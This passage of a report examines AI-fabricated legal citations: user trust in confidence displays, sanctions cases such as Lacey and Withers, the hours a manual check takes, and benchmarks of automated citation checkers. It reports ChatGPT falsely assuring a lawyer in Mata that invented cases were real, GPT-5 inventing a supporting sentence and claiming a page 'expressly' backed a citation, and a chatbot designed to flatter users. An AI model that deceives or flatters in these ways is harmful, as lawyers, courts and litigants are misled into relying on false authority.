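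Numbers carry a different risk, because users can mistake a high score for proof that the answer was checked. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and used them to decide which answers to check. But one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked" the answer. A lawyer who reads a 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol that way may skip the check that would have caught an invented citation.

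Showing uncertainty can discourage people from checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and let them open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the argument or for each word. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. People shown uncertainty for each step opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those shown none, and they also searched the web less. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. The uncertainty figures came from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers did not screen them for quality, so a better-calibrated model might have helped more.

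Links to sources can help people reject wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people AI answers to difficult factual questions. Without links or explanations, people accepted 78% of the wrong answers. Adding links lowered this to 68%, while adding an explanation instead raised it to 83%. With both, it was 77%, so the explanation undid most of the benefit of the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they did not.

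All of those links led to real and mostly relevant pages. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) also tested irrelevant links, by showing some of its 303 participants links taken at random from other people's questions. They trusted these answers less than answers with relevant links, but more than answers with no links. Participants checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, even though they only had to move the mouse over a number to see the address. Similarly, a fabricated case probably makes an argument look supported, and most readers probably never look it up.

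General disclaimers seem to help the least. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 and found that 70% already believed AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general reminders of this and preferred instructions such as "Verify the results", although some wanted to know how. The survey measured which wording people like, which may differ from what makes them check. About one in nine of those who described their habits said they check when something looks suspicious, but this habit won't catch an invented citation that looks perfect.

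*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels in an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A banner stating that they were talking to an AI did not change how they saw the chatbot. Stronger warnings did, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Legal research is a different task, but lawyers see the same notice every day, and there is little reason to expect it to work better on them.

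*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. When a chatbot made a checkable claim, it invoked research, experts or another authority 31.9% of the time but gave a written web address only 1.33% of the time. Users asked for support or disputed the claim in 28.7% of these exchanges. The ratio of questions to objections was slightly higher for hedged answers. The transcripts don't show whether anyone opened a link or searched elsewhere, so people may check more than this suggests. But asking "Are you sure?" also counts as checking, even though it only returns the question to the system that made the claim.

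People may learn more from personal experience than from any notice. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they check at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Students who check more will also find more fabrications, so we can't tell from the survey whether the checking or the experience came first.

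### What the court orders reveal

Court orders contain little about the signals that signers saw. The best-known exception is *Mata*, where screenshots preserved ChatGPT's false assurance that its cases were real. In *Farris*, the judges did not ask Howe what CoCounsel had displayed. Demir mentions a newer order, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, issued by a federal court in New York in October 2026. The person who wrote the filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, but the admission does not show whether the tool had flagged any of them. Charlotin's list has no column for warnings or hedges, so it does not show whether signers ignored a signal or never received one.

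Judges have had little reason to ask whether the tool showed that it was unsure, because the signer answers for the filing either way. But such a signal could matter when a judge decides whether someone acted in bad faith by deliberately not checking. A notice that appears under every answer is weak evidence that the signer suspected a false citation, while a "case not found" note beside one citation would be strong evidence. To see what the tool displayed, a judge can order the signer to hand over the complete conversation, including answers not used in the filing.

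Even complete conversations from every sanctions case would give a one-sided picture of abstention. When a model declines to name a precedent and the user drops the argument or finds a real precedent, no false citation reaches a judge, so the conversation is not among those cases.

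## Why lawyers and self-represented litigants file unchecked citations

The person who signs a filing can look up every case in it, whatever a tool displays. Properly checking an ordinary brief takes several hours, which helps explain why people skip it. But a check usually reveals a fabricated case within the first minute or two, and many signers did not check for even that long.

### The manual check

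The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), checked their citations only after filing them. Most of the examples below come from their sworn lists of corrections. The times in minutes are assumptions, because nobody seems to have published data on how long it takes to check citations.

| Step | Example of an error it catches | Assumed minutes per citation |
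|---|---|---|
| Find the decision in a primary source, such as a court's website or a case law database | *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, which does not exist | 1 |
| Match the name, reporter, court and year | A real case name with another case's volume and page | 1 |
| Read the cited page | *Wellpoint*, cited to page 119 instead of 123 | 3 |
| Compare any quotation word for word | A sentence about "a sword and a shield" that is not in *Aetna* | 1 |
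| Confirm the holding | *National Steel*, cited for a rule about insurers' files when it supports only a general point about privilege | 10 |
| Confirm that the decision is still good law | A case that a later court has overruled | 2 |

That adds up to 18 minutes per citation, or six hours for a brief with 20 citations. The total depends mostly on how long it takes to confirm each holding, and ranges from a little over four hours at 5 minutes per holding to more than nine hours at 20 minutes. The first two steps take only 40 minutes for the whole brief and catch nearly every fabricated case.

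Confirming the holding takes longest because the cited page can be misleading. A passage that seems to support the lawyer's point may come from a dissent, or from the judge's summary of an argument the court went on to reject. For the last step, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that undermine it. The best known are Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw.

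Even the corrections in *Lacey* contained an error. Two lawyers swore to separate lists of corrections, and both lists cite *Boone v. Vanliner* as 9 Ohio St. 3d 209, when the decision is in volume 91.

Even a perfect check of every citation can't reveal a case that the brief should have cited but didn't. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls this an error of omission and points out that finding one means redoing the research. One New York judge has called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

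### ABA Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest organization of American lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, its guidance on generative AI. Under the opinion, the right amount of review depends on the tool and the specific task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

A lawyer would need to test a tool extensively to justify checking its citations less. Suppose a lawyer has checked 100 citations from a tool and found no errors. With 95% confidence, that only rules out error rates above about 3%, and at that rate a brief with 20 citations has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. To be equally confident that the chance is below 5%, the lawyer would need about 1,170 correct citations in a row.

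Those citations would also have to come from the same version of the tool, used for similar work. An article in the National Law Review calls the opinion inconsistent because it describes AI tools as "a rapidly moving target" but lets lawyers rely on past experience with them. Williams adds that lawyers can't get the evidence from someone else, since nobody publishes error rates for each tool and task. The New York State Bar Association has conceded that independent benchmarks are not available.

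Courts rarely accept less than a full check of the citations in a filed brief. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*, as the law firm Steptoe reports. The court wrote that confirming the AI's citations were real and roughly on topic was not enough, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason."

### What filers say when courts ask

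404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, starts from Charlotin's list and draws on court records in which lawyers explained themselves. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. All but one of the examples in this table come from that article.

| Explanation | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | An Indiana lawyer with three days to file had a paralegal write the brief and did not review it carefully |
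| Ignorance that models invent cases | A California lawyer, fined $10,000, said he had not known that AI often fabricates sources |
| Trust in a legal brand | A lawyer in Washington, D.C., had never had a problem with Lexis's AI product and ignored its warning to double-check |
| Delegation | A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired a freelance paralegal and did not look up the cases in the draft |
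| Reliance on co-counsel | A Mississippi lawyer let a colleague from another firm add his signature to filings he had not read (*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*) |
| AI editing | The Washington lawyer also put the brief through ProWritingAid and Grammarly, and said quotations had appeared without the lawyer noticing |
| One AI used to check another | A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified AI-generated citations with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted tool, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database |

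The article can't show how common each explanation is, because the reporters chose cases in which a lawyer had given an explanation. The lawyers were also trying to limit the damage to their careers. One New York lawyer blamed vertigo, head colds and malware that had supposedly changed the citations.

A short deadline is a believable reason for not reading 20 decisions in full, but a poor one for not typing 20 citations into a search box. Not knowing that AI tools can invent cases was a more believable reason in early 2023, when Schwartz used ChatGPT in *Mata*, than it is now. It also explains only part of the failure, since lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite even when a trusted human colleague found them.

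The Louisiana explanation is hard to assess because the lawyer could not give the court the research history. The colleague who had produced the citations was suspended from practice. An AI feature can return a convincing answer about a case that doesn't exist, whereas a database lookup returns either the decision or nothing.

AI editing can also introduce errors into a brief after someone has checked it. A group of Michigan lawyers told a court that AI had put incorrect text into their descriptions of five cases, and that an internet failure shortly before midnight had disrupted their final verification. Filers can catch such errors by checking the final version, or by comparing it with the checked one in a word processor, which marks every changed word in seconds.

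After his law clerk used AI, a Texas lawyer banned staff from using it and required them to give him a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage highlighted. The printout rule is better because it works even when he doesn't know where a citation came from. But it only works if the printouts come from a court's website or a case law database, because a chatbot can also write the text of a fake decision, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*.

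### Lacey v. State Farm: two firms, no check

In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to manage disputes over evidence, asked the two sides in *Lacey* for short briefs about confidential documents. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff, Jackie Lacey. Trent Copeland of Ellis George was preparing for another trial, so he emailed his colleagues an outline. He didn't tell them that he had researched it partly with CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool.

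The K&L Gates lawyers turned the outline into a brief. Ryan Keech, a partner there, commented on the argument but did not check the citations. He assumed that Ellis George would check them before filing, while Copeland assumed that someone already had. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

Wilner emailed the lawyers about two authorities he could not confirm. They fixed those two and resubmitted the brief the same day with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. At 18 minutes per citation, a full check at that point would have taken about eight hours. Wilner rejected the briefs, denied Lacey the evidence she wanted and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, most of it for his own fees for dealing with the problem. He wrote that the fake authorities had persuaded him, "or at least intrigued" him, until he looked them up.

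K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools until they had completed training in them, and neither of its lawyers on this brief had access. The restriction made no difference, because another firm emailed them the AI-generated material. Asking Copeland where the cases came from, or writing down who was to check them, would probably have prevented the problem.

### Sullivan & Cromwell: rules that nobody followed

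On April 18, 2026, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote to a bankruptcy judge in New York to apologize for an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations. The firm is among the most prestigious on Wall Street and advises OpenAI. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) quotes the apology at length. Lawyers at an opposing firm had found the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

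The firm had the kind of safeguards that consultants recommend. It required lawyers to complete two training modules before they could use AI, tracked who had done so, and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything." Dietderich conceded that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy. The firm's ordinary citation review, which was separate, then missed the false citations.

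The motion and related papers needed roughly 40 corrections, including wrong volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases. Some corrected ordinary human errors, and a few changed only the format of a citation. But a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss 40 only if the draft had about 200. It seems more likely that the review was cursory or skipped much of the text.

Above the Law suspects that reviewers relax as AI takes over more of the drafting, though it admits it doesn't know how much of this firm's work was automated. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm later reviewed its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI. The firm was therefore able to do this kind of review. Lawyers are more likely to follow a policy if a named person has to certify each citation before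 the firm files anything, because the firm can then inspect the certifications as well as training records.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen: four lawyers on two sides

*Withers* began as a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and a small city in Mississippi. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and, as the court's rules require, a local lawyer. In late 2025 Judge Sharion Aycock found citations to six nonexistent cases in their filings, four in the city's and two in Withers's. The *Sanctions Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi on June 8, 2026, describes what each lawyer did.

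| Lawyer | Role in the false citations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Withers's lead lawyer | Drafted with an AI program called First Drafts and checked nothing | $2,500 and a two-year ban from the court |
| Withers's local lawyer | Discussed the drafts with the lead lawyer but did not look up the cases | $1,000 and removal from the case |
| The city's lead lawyer | Used AI research software and ignored her own firm's rule to verify its output | $3,500 and a two-year ban from the court |
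| The city's local lawyer | Did not read the filings that carried his signature | $1,000 and removal from the case |

Aycock also removed the two lead lawyers from the case. The city's lead lawyer first said her firm's software covered the states where the firm usually practiced, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, the lawyer said the tool was supposed to cover the region. Aycock believed neither her nor Withers's lead lawyer, who said she hadn't known what a hallucinated case was. Two months after apologizing in person, that lawyer cited more nonexistent authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

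All four lawyers first learned of the fake cases from the judge's order. Neither side had checked its own citations or noticed the other's fake ones. The opposing lawyers flagged the problem in *Mata*, but here the judge had to. The trial did not go ahead on the scheduled date, and both clients had to find new lawyers.

The local lawyers were supposed to provide a second check by signing the filings, but each lead lawyer could count on a local lawyer's signature even if no one had read the cases. Aycock described the local lawyers' role as acting as a "rubberstamp".

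### Automation bias and misplaced trust in people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Williams explains that measuring how well people rely on a tool requires knowing both how often they accept its correct output and how often they catch its errors. Researchers have measured such rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. Existing studies of legal AI count the tools' errors but don't measure how often lawyers catch them.

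The closest evidence comes from the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, in which people seldom opened source links. In Kim's experiment, even those who opened a link usually failed to correct a wrong answer. These participants were answering general questions with little at stake, so lawyers should do better. But the law students in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues also handed in some hallucinations, so legal training does not fully protect against them.

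Automation bias may explain why the lawyer trusted Lexis after months without a problem, but it does not explain Keech or the local lawyers in *Withers*, who trusted their colleagues and didn't know they had used AI. Keech told the court that his long experience with Copeland was the reason he had not doubted the citations. Warnings about AI do little for lawyers who don't know that AI was used.

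An experiment could separate lawyers' trust in AI from their trust in colleagues. Researchers could give lawyers the same brief with planted false citations, tell half of them that an AI wrote it and the other half that a colleague did, and count how many of the false citations each group finds. If both groups missed the same number, firms would do better to improve their ordinary citation checks than to add training about AI.

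### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Lawyers use AI largely to save time, and a six-hour check uses up some of the time saved. Yuvaraj's "verification-value paradox", as Williams summarizes it, is that the more work AI does, the more a lawyer has to verify by hand, which often leaves little net benefit. *Caveat Lector* (2024) had already argued that checking every output largely defeats the purpose of using a language model.

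Whether this is true depends on what the lawyer would have done without AI. A lawyer who researches a brief by hand also has to read the cases, so using AI doesn't add that work. The table uses assumed hours to compare two briefs with 20 citations each. In both, the lawyer has to replace a few bad citations from the AI.

| Task | Unfamiliar law, by hand | Unfamiliar law, with AI and a full check | Familiar law, by hand | Familiar law, with AI and a full check |
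|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading or checking them | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Replacing bad citations | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Writing and editing | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total hours** | **20** | **12.5** | **6.5** | **10.5** |

On unfamiliar law, AI saves the lawyer 7.5 hours even with a full check. Without any check it would appear to save 15.5 hours, so checking takes about half of that saving. On familiar law, AI adds four hours, because it replaces cases the lawyer already knows with cases that someone has to read. The lawyer can avoid this by supplying the cases and asking the AI only to help with the writing.

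As Liu and colleagues point out, newer models may strengthen the paradox because they cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

There is some evidence that AI saves time, but it does not show whether the savings remain once citations are checked. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which language models helped law students draft documents faster. Thomson Reuters' *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers* advertises savings of up to 240 hours a year. That is a seller's upper limit, and it equals only forty checks of six hours each. A useful study would time lawyers from the assignment to a fully checked brief, with and without AI.

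Until someone does that, the paradox seems to hold only for some work. It is strongest for short, routine filings by experienced lawyers, where checking can take longer than writing the document. Under these assumptions, lawyers working in an unfamiliar field gain the most from AI, but they are also the least likely to sense that a case sounds wrong.

Software can shorten the check by looking up citations and comparing quotations automatically. On the assumptions above, those steps and matching the names take only one of the six hours, and most of the other five are spent reading.

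### People without a lawyer

At least one side has no lawyer in about three quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year in American state courts, according to figures collected by Lou and Shin. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. Without a chatbot, these people often have no help at all, so the verification-value paradox hardly applies to them. AI can turn an incoherent complaint into one that a judge can follow, which is still useful to them even if checking it takes days.

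Self-represented litigants are badly placed to check citations. Anyone can look up most published decisions for free, but a decision cited by its Westlaw number is harder to check because a reader without a subscription can't use the number to tell whether the decision exists. Free copies may also lack the page numbers of the printed reporter, which makes it difficult to confirm a citation to a specific page. Liu and colleagues found that missing page data hampered even their checking software. Shepard's and KeyCite are paid services too, although some public law libraries offer them to visitors.

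Confirming a holding takes skill, though it doesn't require a subscription. Lou and Shin argue that people without legal training write the prompts most likely to produce errors and are also the least able to detect them. A chatbot's answer will seem especially convincing when it repeats a litigant's own mistaken idea of the law and cites a case for it. Williams knows of no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

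Self-represented litigants also get less warning than lawyers do. Lawyers have training courses, ethics opinions and frequent stories about colleagues in trouble. Pfefferkorn points out that more courses and bar opinions won't solve the problem for people outside the profession. Judges in Colorado and Washington State have observed that self-represented litigants often don't know that AI can invent cases. Many will have only one lawsuit, so they can't learn from a first mistake as a lawyer might.

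The most realistic advice for self-represented litigants is to cite fewer cases. If they find three decisions on a free website, read them and cite only those, the checking takes about an hour at the assumed rate, or perhaps an afternoon for a beginner. Three real cases are also likely to help a judge more than the twenty a chatbot might supply.

Canadians can check more for free because CanLII, a nonprofit website funded by the country's law societies, publishes decisions from courts across Canada. Canadian courts give their decisions neutral citations, made up of the year, the court and a number, and they number the paragraphs, so a reader can find the case, the passage and the quotation without a commercial database. CanLII also lists later decisions that cite a case, which helps readers check whether it is still good law.

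Canadians nevertheless file invented citations, as Vernier's list shows. Free access can't help people who don't know they need to check. It may still prevent many false citations, but nobody can tell from the national lists.

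## How well software can check citations before filing

A drafting tool or a court's filing system can run citation-checking software automatically, which helps even people who don't know they should check. Current software finds nearly all citations to cases that don't exist. It is less reliable at detecting when a real case doesn't support the argument, and it also flags many sound citations.

### Finding the case and checking what it supports

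A citation checker can do two jobs. An existence lookup searches a database for the cited volume, reporter and page, and returns any decision it finds there. Support checking compares what the filing says about a decision with the decision itself.

Checking whether a cited case exists is simple enough that Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, offers it for free. A user submits up to about fifty pages of text, and the software finds the case citations and looks up each one. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists the possible results.

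| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found | CourtListener has a decision at that volume and page | 576 U.S. 644 (*Obergefell v. Hodges*) |
| Several matches | The citation fits more than one decision | 1 H. 150 (one case from Ohio, one from Hawaii) |
| Unknown reporter | No such series of books exists | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| Not found | The citation has a valid form, but CourtListener has no match | 1 U.S. 200 |

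A checker can find a decision at the cited volume and page even when the citation is wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the decision at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. A checker therefore has to compare the case names too, while allowing for abbreviations such as "FOP" for "Fraternal Order of Police".

To check support, software has to get the text of the cited decision, find the relevant passage and judge whether it backs the filing's statement. The last step is hard because a passage on the right subject can easily look like support when it isn't. Lawyers also argue by analogy, so a decision can support a statement without using similar wording.

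### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to measure how well AI does both jobs. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are the older models' answers about court holdings. Liu and colleagues had rechecked these answers in Westlaw and found 258 of them wrong.

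Liu and colleagues tested software that works in a loop. A language model lists the citations, quotations and holdings in a text and marks each as correct, false or pending. It then chooses an action, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web, or searching a decision it has already fetched. It updates the list after each action and must stop after 30 steps. GPT-5 caught the most errors of the five models that ran in this loop. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and access to CourtListener.

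The two measures of performance are recall, the share of errors that the software flagged, and precision, the share of its flags that were right.

| | How the error arose | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall by kind of error** | | | |
| Non-existent citation | Random numbers with the name of a reporter that doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | Name or location swapped with that of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
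| Wrong pincite | An earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Synonyms in place of one or two words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented case | A holding that a language model altered or got wrong | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| **Recall overall** | | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| **Precision overall** | | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 missed fewer errors, but most of its flags were false alarms. Without search tools, it caught far fewer errors, only 58.2%.

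Some of these scores are probably too high. One of the planted citations is "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", and because no such reporter exists, software can reject it without searching for the case. Chatbots usually cite their invented cases to a real reporter, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese* in *Mata*. More than half of the misrepresented cases come from older models' wrong answers, which may be easier to spot than a lawyer's subtle overstatement. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 both now have successors, which may do better.

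GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per text and reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the texts. Running out of steps accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed, and another 30.6% had more basic causes, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. It wasted steps in 39.7% of the texts by looking up the same citation more than once, typically because it kept searching after a dead end instead of concluding that the citation was false. Sometimes it searched again for a quotation it had already found, using slightly different wording, and then treated the correct result as doubtful. Claude Code was more efficient, and only 7.4% of its calls to search tools repeated an earlier one.

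A full brief would need a much higher step limit. The texts average about 3.5 citations, so GPT-5 took four or five steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would take nearly 90 steps. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

### Errors that models miss even with the right page

Claude Code caught almost none of the wrong pincites. Its recall rises to about three quarters when these errors are excluded. Liu and colleagues attribute the missed pincites to missing page numbers in free databases. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 19.9% of the decisions the models fetched lacked page numbers or usable text.

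In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), Verma, who works at Bloomberg, avoided the database problem by giving models the text of the cited page. He took about 2,750 real citations from court opinions and briefs, replaced some of the cited cases with unrelated ones, and changed only the page number in others. He then asked 14 model configurations whether each citation supported the sentence it was attached to.

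The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. A wrong page is usually harmless, but detecting one resembles detecting a misrepresented case, because the model is given a text on roughly the right subject that does not support the claim.

In one example, a sentence quoted a decision as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma substituted a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 still accepted the citation, supporting its answer with a sentence it had made up and attributed to the page. About two thirds of the misses he examined included a similar claim that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" contained the support. A lawyer who reads only the checker's explanation could easily believe it.

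An ordinary text search would have caught many of the wrong page numbers that GPT-5 missed. In the missed cases where the sentence contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time.

Verma also told the models, in a stricter prompt, to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. These are some of the results for briefs.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | With the stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged | With the stricter prompt |
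|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 77.3% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 91.0% | 14.4% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.0% | 89.0% | 14.4% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 89.2% | 11.9% | 19.0% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more skeptical of everything but no better at telling good citations from bad. That seems right for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but too pessimistic for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught many more errors while raising few extra false alarms.

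The labels used to score the models are also imperfect. Three legal analysts labeled 23 citations from opinions and 23 from briefs, and they agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the substituted pages may also support the sentence by chance, in which case the models' scores are slightly too low.

### How many flags would be right in a real brief

Precision depends on the share of citations that are false. In LePhantomCite, about a quarter are false (1,107 of 4,499), because Liu and colleagues wanted plenty of errors to test. A real draft should contain a smaller share. Suppose that 5% of its citations are false, which is close to the 6.57% that GPT-5.1 invented in their drafting experiment, and that the software still flags sound citations at the same rate as in the benchmark.

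| Step | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| False citations flagged in the benchmark (1,107 × recall) | 934 | 695 |
| All flags (previous line ÷ precision) | 2,290 | 914 |
| Flags on sound citations (the difference) | 1,356 | 218 |
| Share of the 3,392 sound citations flagged | 40.0% | 6.4% |
| In 1,000 new citations, flags on the 50 false ones | 42 | 31 |
| Flags on the 950 sound ones | 380 | 61 |
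| **Share of flags that are right** | **10%** | **34%** |

This calculation is approximate. Liu and colleagues scored flagged passages, and one citation can have several, such as a quotation and a page number. They also tested only 390 of the 1,300 texts, and the calculation applies those scores to all 1,300.

Software that raises this many false alarms can still save work. In a brief with 20 citations, one of them false, GPT-5 would flag about eight and Claude Code about two. At the 18 minutes per citation assumed earlier, manually checking all 20 would take six hours. Checking only the flagged ones would take about two and a half hours with GPT-5 and a little over half an hour with Claude Code. But a lawyer who did this would miss the false citation about 16% of the time with GPT-5 and 37% with Claude Code.

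### Genuine cases that free databases lack

Some false alarms occur because the free database is missing a genuine case. The briefs that Liu and colleagues collected contain 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them (about 10%), mostly Westlaw or Lexis numbers. At that rate, if 5% of the citations in a draft were fabricated and the lookup found none of those, about two-thirds of its "not found" results would be genuine citations.

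Models differ greatly in how often they flag a genuine citation as false when CourtListener does not find it. Of the 132 such citations in the test texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

When GPT-5, one of the more careful models, could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the same case with the same number. Claude Code, another of the more careful models, instead searched CourtListener for the text of the decision without using the number. This method avoids false alarms but doesn't check the number, so it could miss a mismatch like the one in *Bevins*, where the Westlaw number led to a different case.

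Better models can't fully make up for missing data. Of the 132 citations, GPT-5 left 33 undecided because it found no conclusive evidence. The federal courts' own records system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. In Canada, people can search CanLII for free, but Liu and colleagues point out that it bars AI agents, so open-source checkers can't use it.

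The Free Law Project is trying to close some of these gaps. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) announced the lookup with nearly ten million citations, and the database now has more than 18 million. According to *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's Full Functionality* (O'Diah, 2026), the organization is scanning more American case law and building a free tool to check whether a case is still good law.

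### Checkers in use

Since May 2026, people have been able to connect CourtListener to Claude and other AI assistants for free. O'Diah suggests prompts such as "Verify every citation in this brief and flag anything that looks off". In August, Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) announced a similar connection to Google's product for lawyers. The test of Claude Code is a useful guide to how well this works, because it gave the agent CourtListener's tools in much the same way. Users still have to set up the connection and ask for a check.

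Charlotin has built a checker called PelAIkan and attaches its reports to some entries in his list. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge warned a self-represented litigant without determining whether the brief contained hallucinations. PelAIkan found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. Cases like this show that PelAIkan can find errors a court did not identify, but not how many it misses or how often it flags sound citations. Another checker, cite.review, is free and open-source. Its maker, Chang, explains in the site's *FAQ* that many similar products are paid and closed.

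Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis sell tools that analyze an uploaded brief, including Westlaw's Quick Check and Lexis's Brief Analysis. The companies' databases include Westlaw and Lexis numbers, printed page numbers and the history of each case, information that a better model can't provide. Their tools should therefore raise fewer of the false alarms that are a problem with free checkers. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Verma tested a commercial checker, however, so their results can't confirm this. LePhantomCite could be used to test it, and Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies audit such tools with LePhantomCite before buying them.

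An earlier Princeton thesis, *Fact or Fiction?*, tested five models on real answers from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and concluded that the larger ones, including GPT-4o, could reliably evaluate legal text. Verma's results are a reason for caution, because GPT-4o flagged about a third of the sound citations in his test on court opinions.

Courts can use checkers too. Thomson Reuters offers a version of Quick Check for judges, and Liu and colleagues propose that courts screen documents automatically when people file them. They cite a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that uses AI to look for defects in default judgments, which courts enter against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Screening every filing would make the base-rate problem worse, because many filings contain no AI-written text. If 1% of citations were false, about 9% of Claude Code's flags would be right, and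 about 2% of GPT-5's. A clerk could use such flags to decide what to read, but a court should not reject a filing because of a flag.

### Should checkers test for legal warrant?

A decision can exist and contain the rule a lawyer states, yet still be the wrong authority for the case. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should therefore judge legal AI by whether each important claim has "legal warrant". A claim has warrant if its source meets five conditions:

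- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in the relevant court and at the relevant stage of the case (its "posture").
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not appear as binding law.

A person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs might ask a chatbot whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. If the chatbot agrees and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the appellate rules, it has cited a real rule on the right subject. But that rule covers ordinary civil cases, and the next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone told on day 40 that the deadline was 30 days might give up an appeal that was still open.

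Taranukhin and Shwartz also want to score how a system responds when it lacks grounds for a full answer. It might ask for a missing fact, correct a mistake in the question, or answer only part of the question. A system that refused every question would make no false claims, but it would score badly for withholding answers it could support.

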